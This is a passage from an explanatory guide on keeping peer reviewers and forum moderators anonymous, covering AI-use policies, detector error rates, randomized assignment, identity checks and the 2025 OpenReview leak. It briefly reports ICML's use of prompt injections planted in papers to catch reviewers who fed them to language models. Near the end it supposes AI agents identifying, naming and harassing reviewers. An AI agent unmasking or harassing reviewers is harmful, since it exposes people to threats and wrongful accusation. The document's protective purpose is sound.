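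Conferences have different rules on reviewers' use of AI. ICLR's 2026 rules prohibit reviewers from using AI to generate reviews, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). ICML 2026 had more than one policy. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the organisers used prompt injections (planted instructions that a language model will read and follow) and found several hundred reviews that broke one of the policies. If the instructions are in the submitted paper, this method would not detect a reviewer who gives a model only their own finished review, though that reviewer might still be breaking the rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) cites separate 2026 documents for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so someone reviewing for all three needs to check each one.

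A chair who wants reviews rewritten to hide each reviewer's writing style should state in the venue's policy which model reviewers may use, where it may run, and whether it may change content or only style. A simpler option is for the venue to rewrite the reviews itself and have each reviewer approve the result. Reviewers then don't have to decide whether using a model to stay anonymous counts as misconduct.

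### Detectors and the figures for ICLR 2026

Software that detects AI text may flag a normalized review as machine-written. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors, two of them commercial, and all five labelled some polished human reviews as AI-generated. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a detector called MELD flagged 39.5% of human-written reviews that a model had only polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* warns that even a low error rate would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

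AI detectors also miss some AI-written text. Malik and Awan suggest that heavy rewriting may hide both a text's writer and its use of AI, and *Twice-Told Critiques* cautions that an unflagged review isn't necessarily human-written.

The published estimates for ICLR 2026 depend heavily on the detector. The best-known figures cover 75,000 reviews and come from Pangram Labs, which makes a detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's EditLens detector with its own method on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen papers.

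| Estimate | AI-generated | Partly AI-written or AI-edited | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 75,000 reviews | over 21% | 39% | about 40% |
| EditLens, sample | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect, same sample | 5% | 61% | 34% |

If the sample is typical, ICLR received either about 18,000 AI-generated reviews or about 3,750, but nobody has the true labels. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that the higher figures include many reviews that people wrote and a model polished, so they are a poor measure of how many reviews broke the rules. Sem-Detect may undercount AI-generated reviews, because it tends to put doubtful cases in the middle category.

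By all three estimates, however, a model had some part in well over half of the reviews. In the German translation case of 2011, a single machine-processed review gave its writer away. Smooth, impersonal prose would have been ordinary at ICLR in 2026, so a reviewer there who rewrites alone takes less of a risk than the students did. Rewriting alone can still expose a reviewer in a field where few people use these tools.

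A venue that normalizes its reviews should tell authors so, because some of them will run the text through an AI-text detector and complain. It should also stop using detectors on the rewritten versions. If the chair investigates a suspected AI-generated review, the reviewer's original draft is better evidence. Only the chair should be able to read that draft, and the venue should delete it when the complaint period ends.

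## Changing the review or moderation procedure

Rewriting a review's text can't hide its timestamp or change the list of people who might have written it. Organisers can weaken those clues by changing who takes part, how decisions are labelled and when they become public. Several of these changes can backfire, and most do little against a searcher who is already on the committee.

### A larger or unpublished list

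The invented review about fish DNA had four plausible writers, and style evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 made the leading suspect 87% likely to be the writer. If the chair recruits four more people who know how DNA moves in rivers, the same evidence makes that suspect only 74% likely. Recruiting forty experts in other subjects would make the committee look safer but wouldn't protect this reviewer, because the authors would rule all forty out. A chair should therefore count the people who could review each kind of paper and recruit where the count is lowest.

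If the list of committee members is unpublished, authors have to guess who is on it. Secrecy is hard to keep, since members know one another and researchers put committee service on their CVs. An unpublished list also deprives reviewers of public credit and prevents outsiders from noticing if, for example, half the committee comes from two laboratories. One compromise is to publish a single list thanking everyone who reviewed in the past three years. Withholding the list gives no protection against a model that identifies the writer from the text alone, as in the ICML test.

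### Assigning papers partly by chance

Large conferences use software to assign papers to reviewers. The software scores each reviewer's fit for each paper using past publications and the reviewers' bids (statements of which papers they would like to review), then finds the assignment with the highest total score. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* that if a conference publishes its scores and assignment code, anyone can rerun the code and learn who reviewed each paper. Even without the published scores, an author could estimate some of them by comparing a paper with the committee's publications.

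One solution is to cap the probability that any one reviewer gets any one paper. The software calculates a probability for every pair of reviewer and paper, choosing the values that give the best expected match without exceeding the cap. It then draws one assignment at random according to those probabilities. Someone who reruns the program can recover the probabilities but can't tell which assignment was drawn.

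With three reviewers per paper, a cap also sets the minimum number of eligible reviewers in each paper's candidate pool, which is three divided by the cap.

| Cap | Reviewers needed per paper | Highest chance that one person wrote a given review | The same after style evidence with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 33% | 91% |
| 50% | 6 | 17% | 80% |
| 25% | 12 | 8% | 65% |
| 10% | 30 | 3% | 41% |

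A 50% cap therefore prevents certainty, but a searcher with good style evidence can still make a well-supported guess. Lower caps send more papers to people who know less about them. On scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best possible total score under a 50% cap. Small committees cannot set the cap as low. On data from a conference with 24 reviewers, a 10% cap was impossible because each paper would have needed at least 30 possible reviewers.

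A single cap can also leave some papers less protected than they could be. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a subject area with three papers that each need one reviewer, and three equally suitable reviewers. Ideally, each reviewer would have a one in three chance of getting each paper. Under a 50% cap, the software may instead give each paper only two possible reviewers, because both arrangements have the same total score. Their method gives less weight to each further increase in a pair's probability, which spreads the chances more evenly. They report that it did well on all five measures of randomness, with slightly lower match quality.

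OpenReview has offered random assignment since 2021, and the AI conference AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023). Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues studied a workshop with 35 reviewers, where the chance of a reviewer getting any given paper was capped at 50%, and a stage of AAAI 2022 with 3,145 reviewers and a 52% cap. In both cases they estimated that the randomness had reduced reviewers' expertise in their assigned papers very little, though they relied on reviewers' ratings of their own expertise. These venues wanted to stop reviewers from arranging to get their friends' papers. Nobody seems to have measured whether random assignment also makes authors worse at guessing their reviewers.

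### New labels and less exact times

If a reviewer's label changes with every paper, readers can't tell at a glance which reviews the same person wrote. OpenReview's guide *Introduction to Groups* shows a reviewer of two submissions with a different anonymous label on each. Filestage makes software for commenting on documents, and its *Understanding anonymous reviews as a reviewer* says that a reviewer keeps the same anonymous ID across all projects with anonymous review. One revealing comment could therefore identify the reviewer in all of those projects.

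Organisers can change labels with almost no effort if they keep a private table of who had which label. A forum could do the same for moderators, giving each one a random label per discussion so that users can still follow the conversation. But a new label doesn't disguise the writing, so a searcher can still try to link the reviews by their text.

Releasing reviews and moderation records late and in batches weakens timing clues. A conference that releases all its reviews at once already hides when each one arrived. A forum can't wait a week to remove a threat, but it can publish its moderation log weekly, in random order, giving only the rule and the week for each action. Activity within half an hour of a moderator's action can be good evidence of who the moderator is, but activity in the same week is weak evidence because almost every regular user is active at some point in the week. Users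 must then wait longer to check whether moderators are treating people fairly. Batching also fails against a user whose agent reloads a page every minute and records when posts disappear, and it hides very little if a journal releases only two decisions every Friday.

### Decisions signed by a group

A notice signed "the moderators" gives an angry user no username to look up. But users also can't tell whether the moderator hearing their appeal is the one who banned them, so the team needs a private record of who took each action and a rule that a different moderator hears the appeal. Each moderator should still log in separately, because with a shared login the team can't tell who acted.

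If the members' names are public, a group signature may lead an angry user to harass the whole team instead of one person. The team should therefore ask every member, including those who seldom make decisions, before adopting one.

The members of a team account also have to share the work. If one of an account's four members makes 95% of its decisions, anyone who attributes a decision to that person will be right 95% of the time. A project with one maintainer gains nothing from a team account until other people join and make some of the decisions. Two small projects could agree to judge each other's most contentious requests, though each maintainer would have to learn the other's code. A maintainer who can't find help is better off removing personal details from public profiles.

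### Rotation

Rotating reviewers and moderators shortens the record that each person leaves. A moderator who serves for three months leaves fewer notices and timestamps to search than one who serves for eight years, but the forum loses experience each time a moderator steps down.

Rotating moderators backfires when outsiders know who served when. Suppose a forum has 12 moderators and picks three at random each quarter. If the rota is public, a decision made in March has three candidates instead of 12. A searcher can narrow the list further by comparing quarters. If the same odd phrase appears in notices from the first and third quarters but not the second, there is about a three-in-four chance that only one moderator's service fits that pattern. Unpublished, overlapping terms make this harder, but former moderators will still know the dates.

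In peer review, rotation can mean sending a revised paper to new reviewers, so that the authors don't collect more text from the same people. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) promised new reviewers for the next few cycles wherever the earlier reviewers' names had leaked. The organisers also replaced the chairs handling nine papers because someone had accessed a chair's identity, though they had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible. If rotation were routine, authors who had done what the first reviewers asked might face opposite demands from the new ones.

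### Limits on bulk access

The limits that could slow a search of forum histories would also slow attempts to link reviews, and a venue can require a login to read old reviews. But these limits also obstruct researchers who study peer review.

ICLR reports that the fault behind the OpenReview leak appeared about three weeks before someone used the site's API to collect names from a large share of ICLR submissions. A strict limit on requests might have kept that collection small, but it would not have stopped an author from looking up the three or four reviewers of one paper.

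### Searchers with a seat on the committee

Some people who try to identify reviewers already have access to the review system because the venue invited them. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview's staff investigated several AI conferences in early 2024 and April 2025 and found 94 fake profiles of reviewers and meta-reviewers (people who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision).

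A dishonest researcher signed up to review under another researcher's name and publication record, gave an email address they controlled, and tried to get assigned their own papers. Conferences often recruit reviewers through open forms, and their chairs checked whether the named researcher was qualified but not who had filled in the form. All 94 impostors had confirmed their email addresses by clicking a link. Of those addresses, 92 were from reputable universities, many of which let members and visitors create extra addresses that can resemble someone else's name.

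Nihar Shah told Retraction Watch (*University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review*, 2025) that OpenReview had blocked all 94 fake reviewer profiles before they could do real damage. He also estimated that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. At that rate, ICLR 2026, with 18,054 reviewers, would have had about 90 fake profiles. He based the estimate on his experience with AI conferences, not on a count, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

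The impostors wanted good reviews for their own papers, and none is reported to have tried to identify other reviewers. But their access would have helped them do so, since many conferences show reviewers one another's signed reviews, and meta-reviewers see the names of everyone reviewing the papers they handle.

Genuine reviewers have this access too. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, surveyed reviewers and meta-reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Of 167 respondents, 12 said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names, 11 of them at venues other than UAI. Some described a reviewer telling a paper's authors who the other reviewers were. Another respondent feared that an author serving as a reviewer could compare fellow reviewers'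 named reviews with the unsigned reviews of the author's own paper.

Hiding reviewers' names from each other would prevent much of this. The main part of the UAI study tested it by randomly dividing reviewers and papers into two groups. Reviewers who couldn't see each other's names averaged 0.53 discussion posts per paper, compared with 0.46 for those who could, though the difference could be due to chance. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's original score for 40% of papers when names were hidden and 50% when they were visible. So hiding names seems to have reduced the influence of seniority without reducing participation. Critics say that knowing a colleague's background helps in weighing their opinion, and one respondent wanted senior reviewers to be able to teach junior ones.

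### Checking identities and limiting access

Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a new reviewer controls the account or email address that submitted the publications they claim. A reviewer could also log in through ORCID, a service that gives researchers lasting ID numbers, if earlier publications carry the same number. ORCID doesn't verify who someone is, so the link to the publications matters more than the number. For people with no such record, an established researcher could vouch for them and share the consequences of any fraud. Chairs should look closely at profiles created just before a deadline. They should also recheck last year's reviewer list before importing it, since an undetected impostor would otherwise receive an invitation every year.

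Strict identity checks also exclude honest reviewers. Requiring a university email address, for example, would exclude a retired researcher who commented on Retraction Watch's article that they still review but no longer have one. Passport checks would catch more impostors, but a leak of stored passport scans linked to reviewing records would do more harm than a leak of names. No identity check can stop a genuine colleague from keeping copies of old reviews.

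Limiting access by need protects against both impostors and real colleagues:

- Reviewers need one another's arguments but can usually do without the names.
- A meta-reviewer needs the reviewers' names for their own papers only, and only until the decision.
- Technical staff can usually work with accounts whose names the system hides, and the system should record every time someone reveals one.
- When the complaint period ends, the venue should close access to the names for everyone except one or two officers.

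Even with these procedures, people can reveal a reviewer's identity by accident. One respondent in the UAI survey recalled a meta-reviewer who named a reviewer in a discussion that was supposed to be anonymous.

### Testing exposure with volunteers

A chair can test whether these measures work by trying to identify volunteers. The UAI trial is a partial model. Its organisers told reviewers in advance that it would compare different kinds of anonymity, but withheld the details so that reviewers would behave normally. They let reviewers opt out, published only totals, and kept the discussion posts private by scoring them with a language model on their own machines. A test meant to identify people needs stricter consent. It should include only those who opt in after learning what it will attempt, which reviews it will use and who will see the results. Someone who doesn't assign papers or choose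 future committees should send the invitations, so that people can refuse without consequences.

The test needs one person to keep the true names and another to try to identify the writers of the unsigned reviews. The searcher should first use only public information, and then the old signed reviews that a committee member might have kept, if their writers agree. Some of the reviews should come from volunteers who are not on the candidate list. Otherwise, the test can't measure whether the searcher declines to name anyone when the right name is missing.

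The useful results are precision, recall and how often the searcher abstained, alongside the score from guessing by topic alone. Estimates from small tests are imprecise. If the searcher identifies six of 30 volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 39%, and even if it identifies none of 30, the true rate could be nearly 10%. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, because the people with most to fear from being identified may not sign up.

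Each volunteer should get their own result privately, with the details that gave them away. The chair should then delete the guesses, the ranked lists, the writing samples, any style profiles, the model's logs and the key to the true names. A file of style profiles would make it easier to identify the same people next year. The test will produce wrong names, often of people who never agreed to take part, and the chair should delete those first. The chair can keep the totals, the method and the model version, but shouldn't report totals for groups of two or three people.

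### Whether to hide the names at all

Some editors and researchers think reviewers should sign their reviews. They argue that anonymity protects reviewers who are careless, abusive or defending their own work, and that signing gives good reviewers credit. Others reply that a junior researcher won't tell a possible future employer that their paper is wrong if each can see the other's name.

The publisher Frontiers accepts parts of both arguments. Its guide *What are the different types of peer review?* says that open review provides transparency and recognition but may make some reviewers less candid. Frontiers compromises by printing reviewers' names on accepted papers while promising, in *Peer review ethics and responsibilities*, not to publish the name of anyone who recommends rejection. So even a publisher that favours named review protects the reviewers most likely to face retaliation.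 However, this policy gives public credit only for favourable recommendations, and if a paper appears despite one reviewer's objection, its authors can rule out everyone named on it when trying to identify that reviewer.

The best evidence that reviewers need protection comes from the ICLR leak. ICLR says that reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion began immediately after the names became public, and that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. ICLR gives no count, and being exposed against one's will in the middle of a decision is different from choosing to sign a review. Still, the leak shows that some people will try to intimidate or influence reviewers they can identify.

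There is less evidence that naming people makes them behave better. In the UAI trial, discussion posts scored 3.71 out of 5 for politeness when other reviewers could see the writer's name and 3.73 when they couldn't. This is a weak test of signed review, because the submitting authors never saw the names and the meta-reviewers always did. Respondents to a survey by Rastogi and colleagues ranked feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important consideration in deciding the policy and politeness as the least.

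Organisers can also hold reviewers accountable without revealing their names to authors. ICLR says it will drop reviewers whom its chairs repeatedly flag for poor reviews. Authors have to trust that this happens, so a venue that hides names should publish how many reviewers it has warned or removed. If it does, keeping names confidential seems better for a small field or a committee with many junior members. Signed review is more reasonable where the reviewers are established and agreed to it from the start.

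Letting each reviewer choose whether to sign can make unsigned reviews easier to attribute. If five of the 12 people who could have reviewed a paper always sign, an unsigned review must have come from one of the other seven. A reviewer who signs favorable reviews but not critical ones also gives a searcher the writing samples needed to attribute the critical ones.

### A workshop with 15 reviewers

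Suppose a workshop has 15 reviewers and 40 papers, and each paper gets three reviews, so each reviewer writes eight. For a typical paper, three reviewers have conflicts and only five of the other twelve know the topic well. If an author considers those five equally likely to have written a given review, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the right reviewer makes the author 83% sure of the name.

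Random assignment helps only a little. A 50% cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned to a paper needs six eligible reviewers. There are only five experts, so each paper's draw would have to include someone from outside the topic. A 60% cap works with the five experts and at least prevents anyone from working out the whole assignment.

Recruiting 15 more people would help if they did an equal share of the reviewing. Each person would then write four reviews, and the chance that a given reviewer wrote a particular review, ignoring its topic, would fall from 6.7% to 3.3%. If the newcomers wrote only two reviews each, the original members would still write six each, and the chance for each of them would fall only to 5%.

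The best option for a workshop of this size is probably for the chair to combine each paper's three reviews into one report, in the chair's own words, and sign it on behalf of the committee. The authors then have no individual review to attribute. At half an hour per paper, this would take 20 hours, and the reviewers would need a chance to correct any mistakes in the report. It would also make the chair the obvious target for complaints, so the chair has to be someone who can withstand them, usually a senior researcher.

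The chair should also hide the reviewers' names from each other and keep the individual reviews out of any public archive. Identity checks are easy here, because the chair can call anyone they don't already know. The chair should tell the reviewers that authors may still narrow the possible reviewers to five people, and let anyone decline a paper without giving a reason.

### A large forum

On a forum with 40 moderators and two million users, the pool of candidates is large, but the moderators' long posting histories may be enough to identify them.

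The most valuable change is to separate moderators' official actions from their personal posts. Each moderator gets a new account used only for moderating and not publicly linked to their old one, and the forum stops marking their personal accounts as moderators. Moderators sign notices as the team and give a standard reason, such as the rule number. The forum publishes a weekly log without usernames and keeps a private log of who did what. A second moderator hears every appeal.

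This works better for new moderators than for existing ones, because users remember who used to moderate and saved copies of the old moderator list will remain after any change to the site. The forum should treat existing moderators as already exposed. They can choose to delete revealing posts, stop handling the most hostile cases or step down, and the forum should not announce when they do.

Under this arrangement, users can no longer notice if one moderator keeps removing posts from the same political side. The forum can partly make up for this by having a small panel, including people who don't moderate, check the private log for such patterns and publish what it finds. The panel's members could see every moderator's decisions, so the forum should show them stable codes instead of moderators' names and reveal a name only when a complaint requires it.

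## Responding when identities become known

Names can get out despite these measures, and organisers may then have only hours to limit the harm. The best-documented example is the OpenReview leak of 27 November 2025, which exposed reviewers' identities at many machine-learning conferences. It affected ICLR 2026 most, because its authors and reviewers were still discussing papers and reviewers could still change their scores.

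### From a software fault to threats

Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), an article on a software vendor's blog, quotes OpenReview's explanation of the leak. A search feature revealed the names of reviewers, authors and area chairs (meta-reviewers) without checking whether the searcher had permission to see them. The fault affected every conference on the site. OpenReview promised to study its access logs, email the people exposed, and contact law enforcement agencies in several countries.

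ICLR published a detailed timeline, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 10:09 | ICLR learns of the fault and alerts OpenReview |
| 11:10 | OpenReview fixes the fault |
| 12:09 | ICLR learns that a file on 10,000 submissions is circulating, and sends takedown requests |
| 16:30 | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their reviews |
| 28 November, 05:30 | ICLR finds public comments on 600 papers naming the reviewers, deletes them and closes public commenting |
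| 10:00 | ICLR tells authors, reviewers and area chairs what it will do |
| 21:30 | OpenReview finishes restoring the earlier versions of the reviews |
| 23:00 | ICLR finishes moving papers to new area chairs |
| 1 December, 22:08 | ICLR emails reviewers about support |

OpenReview fixed the fault in an hour, but someone had already copied the names. ICLR got the last known public copy taken down by 1 December, but nobody can retrieve the private ones. Public commenting stayed open for 13 hours after ICLR froze the reviews. Closing it at the same time might have prevented many of the 600 comments.

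The file covered more than 10,000 papers, which ICLR said was 45% of the conference. ICLR later counted 19,525 valid submissions, so the 45% must refer to a larger total, presumably one that included invalid submissions.

ICLR heard almost immediately of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. It also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. Some reports suggested people had known about the fault since 11 November, so the pressure could have begun at any time during the discussion period.

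### What ICLR did and what it cost

ICLR rejected the simplest remedy, starting again with new reviewers and area chairs, because it would have created an unreasonable amount of work and disrupted other conferences. The original reviewers had written about 76,000 reviews.

ICLR froze the discussion. Reviewers could no longer change anything, so there was no point in threatening or bribing them. The freeze protected the decisions better than it protected the reviewers, because an angry author could still take revenge.

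ICLR then moved each paper to a new area chair, so that people with the leaked file would no longer know whom to influence. It also restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, when the fault had appeared, because nobody could tell which later changes were due to pressure.

The leak also let reviewers look up the authors, which could have affected scores even without threats. This effect was probably small. *Who Pays for Open Review?* compared ICLR 2026 papers that were already public before reviewing began with papers whose authors were harder to look up. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but the rise across the whole range of institutions was only 0.06 to 0.19 points larger for the public papers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

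Intimidating one reviewer could decide whether a paper is accepted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) used a simple model of ICLR 2026 that accepts the papers with the highest average scores. In this model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by a single step, which is two points.

The same sensitivity meant that the reset hurt authors who had persuaded a reviewer honestly. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025 in which 56% to 58% of papers whose scores rose after the authors' reply were accepted, compared with 8% to 12% of papers whose scores stayed the same. Papers whose scores rose were probably better to begin with, so the higher scores don't explain the whole gap. But a score increase clearly helped, and the reset cancelled every increase.

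The new area chairs could still read the authors' replies and the discussion up to the freeze. ICLR asked them to estimate how each paper would have fared if the discussion had continued normally. They had until 6 January, could consult two other chairs on difficult cases, and could ask for a lighter load. Reviewers lost the revisions they had made to their reviews and, in many cases, a discussion that was going well.

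ICLR later reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole but is weak evidence that individual papers were judged correctly. If the new chairs wrongly rejected some papers and wrongly accepted about as many, the overall trend could look the same.

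ICLR's timeline also shows that it was slow to write to reviewers about support. The email went out more than four days after the leak, although strangers could read some reviewers' names on the conference's own pages by the first morning. A short message on the first day, with a contact for reporting threats, would have taken very little effort.

### The same fault at ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review, which used the same platform, described the effect on its process as very minor. Its reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the incident, so only a few very late third reviews could have changed under pressure. OpenReview's server logs showed which nine papers had exposed chairs, so the organisers could replace those chairs and change nothing else.

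A venue has less to repair when identities leak after reviewers have finished, and good logs let it limit repairs to what the leak affected. Finished reviews can still provoke retaliation, so a resubmitted paper may need new reviewers.

Other organisers responded partly by donating to OpenReview. In *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (2025), Pineau, Precup and colleagues pledged $1 million and wrote that OpenReview had handled more than 278,000 submissions that year with less than a third of arXiv's staff. NeurIPS announced another $500,000 in *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* (2025). ICML's organisers said in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) that they would double their donation, partly to pay for security audits and a bug bounty, which rewards people who report faults.

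### What the leak does not show about AI

At ICLR, people exploited a software fault and copied reviewers' names from the platform; no AI agent inferred them. Wang and Luo also distinguish leaks from inference before testing what a searcher can infer when the platform leaks nothing. The leak is good evidence of what some people do once they have reviewers' names, but it is no evidence of how easily an AI could find those names.

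The response depends on how the identities became known. When a software fault exposed them, OpenReview could fix it and check its logs, and ICLR could restore the reviews from a date before anyone had exploited the fault. If an agent identifies a reviewer from the text of a review, there is no fault to fix and probably no log. The search could begin as soon as the authors receive the review, and the agent may also name the wrong person.

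### A response procedure

A programme chair can usually look up whether a claimed name is right. A lead moderator may not know a colleague's legal name and has no need to ask for it. Both should respond in the same way to a right name and a wrong one:

1. Give one standard answer. It might be: "We never comment on who made a decision. Harassing anyone over a decision breaks our rules, whether or not they made it." One person should handle all questions, so that a tired colleague doesn't improvise a different answer.
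2. Save the evidence before asking anyone to delete it. This means the original messages, the addresses of web pages, account names and times. The platform should also keep its access logs, which it might otherwise delete on a schedule. Screenshots alone are weak evidence because they are easy to fake.
3. Contact the named person privately on the same day. They need to know what is public and where, and they may want someone else to read incoming messages for them. Threats may require help from the police or an employer. The person should be able to stop reviewing or moderating without giving a reason.
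4. Ask for the posts to come down. Wikipedia tells editors to undo such a post promptly and then request "oversight", which removes it from the page's history as well. Posts elsewhere are harder to remove. Miraheze's *Training modules/Dealing with online harassment*, a copy of a guide for Wikipedia's volunteers, recommends asking the website's host, especially if it has a team for such cases.
5. Freeze the decision and give it to someone else. The existing review should stay on file as it was before the name came out, and an editor or chair whose role isn't public should decide. On a forum, a second moderator can hear the appeal.
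6. Find out who else is exposed. A list that includes unlisted sub-reviewers probably came from the system or an insider. A single name with a page of reasoning about writing style suggests a guess, and the person's other reviews may then be at risk too.

The fifth step leaves the reviewer's opinion in place because authors could otherwise get rid of a harsh review by publicly accusing anyone of writing it. The chair should replace the review only if the reviewer wants to withdraw or there is evidence that someone influenced it.

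Sixth, the organisers need to establish exactly what an intruder could see. Seven weeks after the OpenReview leak, an attacker exploited a fault in HotCRP, another reviewing platform, and downloaded about 500 papers submitted to the security conference CCS 2026. According to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026), the attacker could not see the reviewers' identities or the reviews. CCS therefore had no need to replace its reviewers, although the authors had reason to worry about their unpublished work.

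### Why everyone has to give the same answer

Refusing to comment protects a reviewer only if the other possible reviewers also refuse. Suppose an author asks all 12 people who could have written a review whether they did. The reviewer doesn't want to lie and declines to answer. Two others also decline, and the remaining nine truthfully say they didn't write it. The author now has only three candidates, so a match in writing style would be far more convincing.

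The nine people who answered did nothing dishonest, and most of them probably thought they were being helpful. The chair should therefore explain the problem when people join the committee and ask everyone, including those with nothing to hide, to decline such questions.

If a chair denies wrong guesses about a reviewer's identity but stays silent about correct ones, the silence confirms the name, and an author can find it by trying one name after another. Under Wikipedia's rule against "outing", which means posting another editor's personal information, editors should neither confirm nor deny the information. They should treat wrong attempts the same as correct ones, since any difference would reveal whether the information was right.

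An organization's actions can confirm an identity as much as a statement can. Observers can work out which names are correct if a conference asks websites to remove only those names, or if a forum gives time off only to moderators whom users have correctly identified. Removal requests should therefore cover every name, correct or not. Private support can differ from person to person, as long as outsiders can't see the difference.

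### When the name is wrong

If an AI agent published 200 names with 90% precision, 20 would belong to people who had no part in the decisions. These people could face the same threats as the real reviewers, with less warning, since some would never have heard of the paper.

Even a name from the conference's own database can be wrong. Impostors have registered as reviewers under other researchers' names, so a leak could lead an angry author to a researcher whose identity was stolen.

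Someone can also pretend to be a reviewer. The Scientist's *Publisher Investigates an Alleged Peer Review Extortion Attempt* describes a researcher who reported emails from a supposed reviewer offering to recommend his paper in return for payment. The journal later rejected the paper, and its reviews raised concerns similar to those in the emails, which suggests the sender had some connection to the process. But the sender's address didn't match that of any invited reviewer, though a real reviewer could have used a second address. The publisher, Wiley, had only screenshots and could not vouch for their authenticity. This evidence was not enough to identify a particular reviewer as the sender.

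Publicly clearing a wrongly accused person can expose the real reviewer. If only two people could have written the review, clearing one identifies the other. With more candidates, it raises the suspicion on those who remain. Suppose the evidence against Candidate A has a likelihood ratio of 20, the evidence against Candidate B has a ratio of 10, and nothing distinguishes the other ten. A's probability of being the reviewer is 50% and B's is 25%. If the chair announces that A didn't write the review, B's probability rises to 50%. If B did write it, the announcement has helped A but doubled the suspicion on the real reviewer.

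The chair can defend A without discussing who wrote the review. The chair can state publicly that the committee takes responsibility for the decision, that the accusation broke its rules, and that the committee will act against anyone who harasses A. The chair can also write to A's employer, who may have received complaints, and explain that A is being harassed and that the committee never comments on who reviewed a paper. The same letter would work for someone the accuser had correctly identified.

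A may still want to deny the accusation, and it would be unreasonable to forbid someone who is receiving threats from doing so. The chair can explain how a denial affects the others and let A decide. If A is in serious danger, the chair may have to clear A anyway, but should first warn the remaining candidates and offer them help, because the accuser may target one of them next. The accuser may also not believe the chair, which would leave A still in danger and the others more exposed.

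### What sanctions can reach

After the leak, ACL warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked names could have their papers rejected without review, be banned for several years, and have their OpenReview account suspended. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* added that offenders could be reported to their institutions. ICLR identified and banned the person who had spread the names widely, and rejected papers by community members who had taken part in the collusion or harassment.

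These penalties can deter people who need to publish at the same conferences throughout their careers. They do little to deter outsiders, and ICLR found that many of the cases it investigated originated outside its community. When the person responsible has no submission to reject, an organiser has to rely on the platform, the person's employer if known, or the police.

An agent has no career to protect, so a sanction works only if it reaches the person running the agent. A platform can block the agent's account, but the operator can open another. The operator may stay anonymous even after a public outcry, as in the matplotlib case. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the organisers can send their evidence to the model's provider and ask it to act against the customer. If the operator runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to contact.

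In peer review, the chair can at least question the paper's authors. Rejecting a paper simply because an agent harassed its reviewers would be a mistake, since a rival could run such an agent to get the paper rejected. Before punishing anyone, the chair should look for evidence linking the agent to the authors, such as messages from an author's account or details that only the authors had.

When nobody can find the agent's operator, the organisers can still make its actions less effective by holding comments from new accounts until a human has checked them and blocking posts that contain committee members' names. Freezing the review also helps if the agent is still trying to get a paper accepted.
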